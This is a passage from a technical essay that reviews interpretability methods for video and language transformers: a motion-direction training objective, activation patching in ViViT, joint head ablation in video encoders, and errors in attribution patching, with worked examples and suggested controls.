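This shows that the answers depend on the vectors. It is weaker evidence that short vectors caused the errors, because the researchers used each clip's correct label to choose which vector to stretch, and this gave the model information about the answer. Stretching the vector for a wrong direction would be a useful control. If the model then switched to the wrong answer just as often, the improvement could come from the label information.

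To strengthen the signal during training, the researchers added an objective called DeltaDirect. If F(t) is the projector's output for frame t, it calculates

δ(t) = average over patches of [F(t+1) − F(t)]

predicted motion = W·δ(t) + b

and penalizes the squared difference between this prediction and a vector of length 1 in the true direction. W and b are trained along with the model and discarded afterwards. The objective rewards the projector for encoding position in such a way that subtracting one frame from the next gives the direction.

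| Test clips | Before training (percent correct) | Trained on questions | With DeltaDirect added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes on artificial backgrounds | 27.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Cut-outs on photographed backgrounds | 25.8 | 61.0 | 72.5 |
| Average of all four sets | 25.9 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| Real videos (chance is 39.7) | 43.1 | 58.6 | 64.5 |

Performance on general video benchmarks stayed about the same or improved slightly. The location of the objective mattered a great deal. Applying it at the last position before the answer, where the failure shows up, gave an average accuracy of only 27.7 percent on the four sets.

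### Copying activations between two clips

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) applied this method to ViViT, a 12-layer video transformer trained to name human actions. The two inputs were clips of a bowling strike and a ball rolling into the gutter. ViViT labelled both as "bowling", so Chereddy asked whether it also represented the outcome.

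The activations for the two clips differed more and more with depth. The length of the difference vector rose from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer, layer 11. Chereddy then copied the output of one attention step or one feedforward step (also called an MLP) from the strike run into the gutter run and measured how much of this final difference appeared:

recovery = ± (length of the change caused by the patch) / (length of the strike–gutter difference)

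The sign is positive if the change points broadly towards the strike activation and negative if it points away.

| Layer | Attention (percent recovered) | Feedforward (percent recovered) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 57 |
| 6 | 44 | 49 |
| 7 | 40 | 43 |
| 8 | 38 | 42 |
| 9 | 44 | 59 |
| 10 | 48 | 43 |

From these results, Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and feedforward steps combine it into a representation of the outcome. Some such division follows from the architecture, since only attention moves information between positions. The measurements add little support for the rest of the claim. The feedforward step scored higher in six of the seven layers, but in five of those the gap was about 7 points or less, and the scores come from a single pair of clips, so how much they would vary is unknown.

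The recovery score can also be high when a patch moves the activation mostly in a direction other than the strike–gutter difference. Suppose that difference is (10, 0) and a patch changes the activation by (1, 5). The change has a length of 5.1, so the score is 51 percent, although the patch moved the activation only 10 percent of the way towards the strike. The 14 scores add up to 672 percent, so they are not shares of a whole.

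Chereddy acknowledges that the result may depend on details of these two clips, such as their backgrounds. A linear probe could tell the clips apart perfectly from the first layer, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. Patching whole layers copies those differences too. One control would be to repeat the procedure with two different strikes. If the recovery scores looked the same, they would not be specific to the outcome.

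ViViT's output was the same for both clips, so the experiment cannot show that the network uses its representation of the outcome. It also doesn't show how the network compares moments in time, since a single late frame is enough to tell whether the pins are standing. A clip and its time-reversed copy would be a better pair for studying direction. The object is in nearly the same place halfway through both, so patching only the middle time step would swap the direction of motion while changing the position very little.

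### Removing attention heads one at a time and together

In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) removed attention heads from four video encoders, each with 24 layers of 16 heads. Removing one head often barely changes performance, so they estimated each head's importance from joint removals:

1. Choose a random quarter of the 384 heads.
2. Replace each chosen head's output with its average over all training clips and positions.
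3. Train a new linear probe on the encoder's output and record how much its accuracy falls.
4. Repeat 3,000 times. A head's importance is the average fall across the roughly 750 trials that included it.

This partly corrects for redundancy. Suppose two heads carry the same signal and either one is enough. Removing a random quarter of the heads that includes one of them also removes the other about a quarter of the time, so the average loss is about a quarter of the loss from removing both. With four interchangeable heads, the other three are all removed only about (¼)³ of the time, so the average loss is less than 2 percent of the loss from removing all four.

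The ranking did identify heads that matter. In V-JEPA, the encoder that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, removing the top quarter of heads lowered accuracy at recognizing actions by 34.3 points, while removing the bottom quarter raised it by 3.9. When the task was to tell whether someone was pushing or pulling an object to the left or right, removing the same top quarter lowered V-JEPA's accuracy by 31.1 points, and removing the corresponding heads in the other encoders lowered theirs by 9 to 21 points. The object's position can reveal the direction in such clips, so part of the loss may come from missing information about position.

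The importance ranking did not identify the most damaging set of heads to remove. Removing the quarter of V-JEPA's heads that attend to the nearest patches lowered action accuracy by 43.6 points, 9.3 more than removing the quarter with the highest importance scores. In two of the other three encoders, removing the local heads also did more damage than removing the highest-scoring ones, and in the third it did about as much.

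Yang and colleagues attribute this to chains of local steps. They kept either the shortest-range half of the heads or the longest-range half, slightly changed the activation at the central patch, and measured the response at the edge of the frame. The long-range heads produced the larger response in the early layers, but the short-range heads did in the deeper layers, because information had travelled from patch to patch. If several heads in each layer can pass the information on, losing one makes little difference, but losing all of them breaks the chain.

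The location of the removed heads could also explain part of the damage. Local heads are more common in the middle layers, so removing them may leave a few layers without most of their heads. One test would be to remove randomly chosen heads instead, matching the number of local heads removed from each layer, and compare the damage.

A head's effect also depends on what comes after it. When Yang and colleagues disabled the feedforward step in a layer, the importance of some heads in that layer changed substantially. After the more important half of the heads was removed, retraining only the feedforward steps restored part of the lost accuracy.

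Training a new probe after every removal avoids a problem in the flyvis tests, where silencing cells could disrupt a decoder trained with those cells active. But the test then measures only what a new probe can decode. A later network trained on the original activations might fail even when the new probe succeeds.

### The replacement can reverse the result

An average output contains no information about the clip being tested. To find out what the removed heads had been contributing, Yang and colleagues also tried giving each head fixed attention weights that depended only on the distance and direction between patches in space and time. The head could still collect information from neighbouring patches, but it no longer compared queries with keys to determine where to attend.

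Fixed weights recovered 56 percent of the accuracy lost with average outputs for the local heads and 27 percent for the heads with the highest importance scores, leaving losses of about 19 and 25 points, respectively. The local heads therefore look more important than the high-scoring heads with average outputs, but less important with fixed weights.

The comparison also helps show where the multiplication happens. With fixed weights, a head only adds up signals from different places and times and doesn't multiply them together. The recovered accuracy therefore doesn't require these heads to multiply. They could be supplying delayed and shifted signals for the feedforward steps to multiply, as a previous-token head supplies shifted signals in a language model. The quarter of the heads with the shortest range in time recovered even more, 75 percent. However, these figures are for recognizing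 actions, and the result for direction could be different.

Chereddy's patches replaced an activation with one from a matched clip, so they tested only what differed between the clips. Copying an activation from the strike run into the gutter run tests whether a component is enough to produce the strike representation, while copying the other way would test whether the component is necessary.

### What takes the place of a cell type

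In flyvis, a cell type has the same parameters in every column, and biologists know it by name. An attention head is the closest equivalent in a transformer, since it applies the same weights at every position. But nobody can look up what head 8 in layer 9 should do, and retraining the network may give that head a different role.

A head's importance can also depend on the task. When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for action recognition and object recognition, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 in V-JEPA but only 0.17 in VideoMAE V2. A head's attention pattern is a weak predictor of its importance. Predictions of V-JEPA's ranking from up to ten measured properties, including attention range, correlated with the actual ranking at only about 0.28.

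Researchers can instead define groups by a measured property, such as attention range. Joseph and colleagues did this when they suppressed nearby attention. The groups are analogous to cell types, but they depend on which property the researcher chose.

Smaller components give more precise answers, but there are more of them to test. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treated each head's query, key, value and output at every token as separate components. They also tested individual feedforward units, although they note that a single unit may not correspond to anything meaningful. Counting each unit once per token, a language model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion such units to test for a 1,024-token prompt.

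Video encoders have the same problem on a smaller scale. Testing all 384 heads of V-JEPA takes 384 runs per clip. Testing each head separately at each of 1,568 patches takes about 602,000 runs, and testing every pair of these head-patch combinations would take about 181 billion.

### Estimating effects in language models

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues compared its estimates with exact patching in language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Using exact patching to check the highest-ranked components reveals which effects the method overestimated, but it doesn't find important components that the method ranked too low.

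Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching identified the important components faster than any alternative they tried, but it missed some for two reasons. One is that softmax is nearly flat when a head attends almost entirely to one position. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores differ by 6, so the higher-scoring position gets a weight of 0.9975. If a patch swaps the scores, that weight actually drops by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.030. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

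This error matters for motion because a head that sharply matches an object between frames is in this flat region. Plain attribution patching could therefore miss the queries and keys of the heads that match objects best.

The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9 through later layers, the total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent changes the estimated total to +0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

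Even exact patching can understate a component's role if later layers compensate for the change. Averaging over many prompts can also hide a component that responds only to a particular name.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of attribution patching in five families of language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network, so corrections based only on the patched component did not help.

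Their own correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor series. If a patch changes a component's activation by δ, the estimate becomes

g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the output and H is the table of its second derivatives. Suppose a component contains two numbers, a and b, and the output is ab. Changing both from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. The gradient predicts a fall of 2, which is the double counting described earlier, and the second-order term adds 1 back, so the corrected estimate is exact.

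For real networks, the correction is only approximate. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, it reduced the error in GPT-2 from 18 to 12 percent, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3 percent. In a Pythia model on the same task, the single-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, while five steps reduced it to 18 percent. Zhang and Wang also describe Guided-AP, a method that learns the errors of attribution patching from a few exact measurements.

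If a and b belong to different components, correcting each estimate separately does not reveal the product. That takes the comparison of joint and single removals described for flyvis. Here the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects by

δₐ·δ_b·∂²(output)/∂a∂b = (−1)·(−1)·1 = +1

Noise analysis averages this mixed second derivative to find a pairwise correlation. Zhang and Wang omit these terms because their number grows with the square of the number of components.

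The exact measurements are feasible for a short list of heads. V-JEPA has 73,536 pairs of heads, but 20 selected heads form only 190. A list based on each head's individual effect would miss heads that can replace one another, so it should also include groups chosen in another way, such as by attention range. The researcher should remove each of these groups as a whole.
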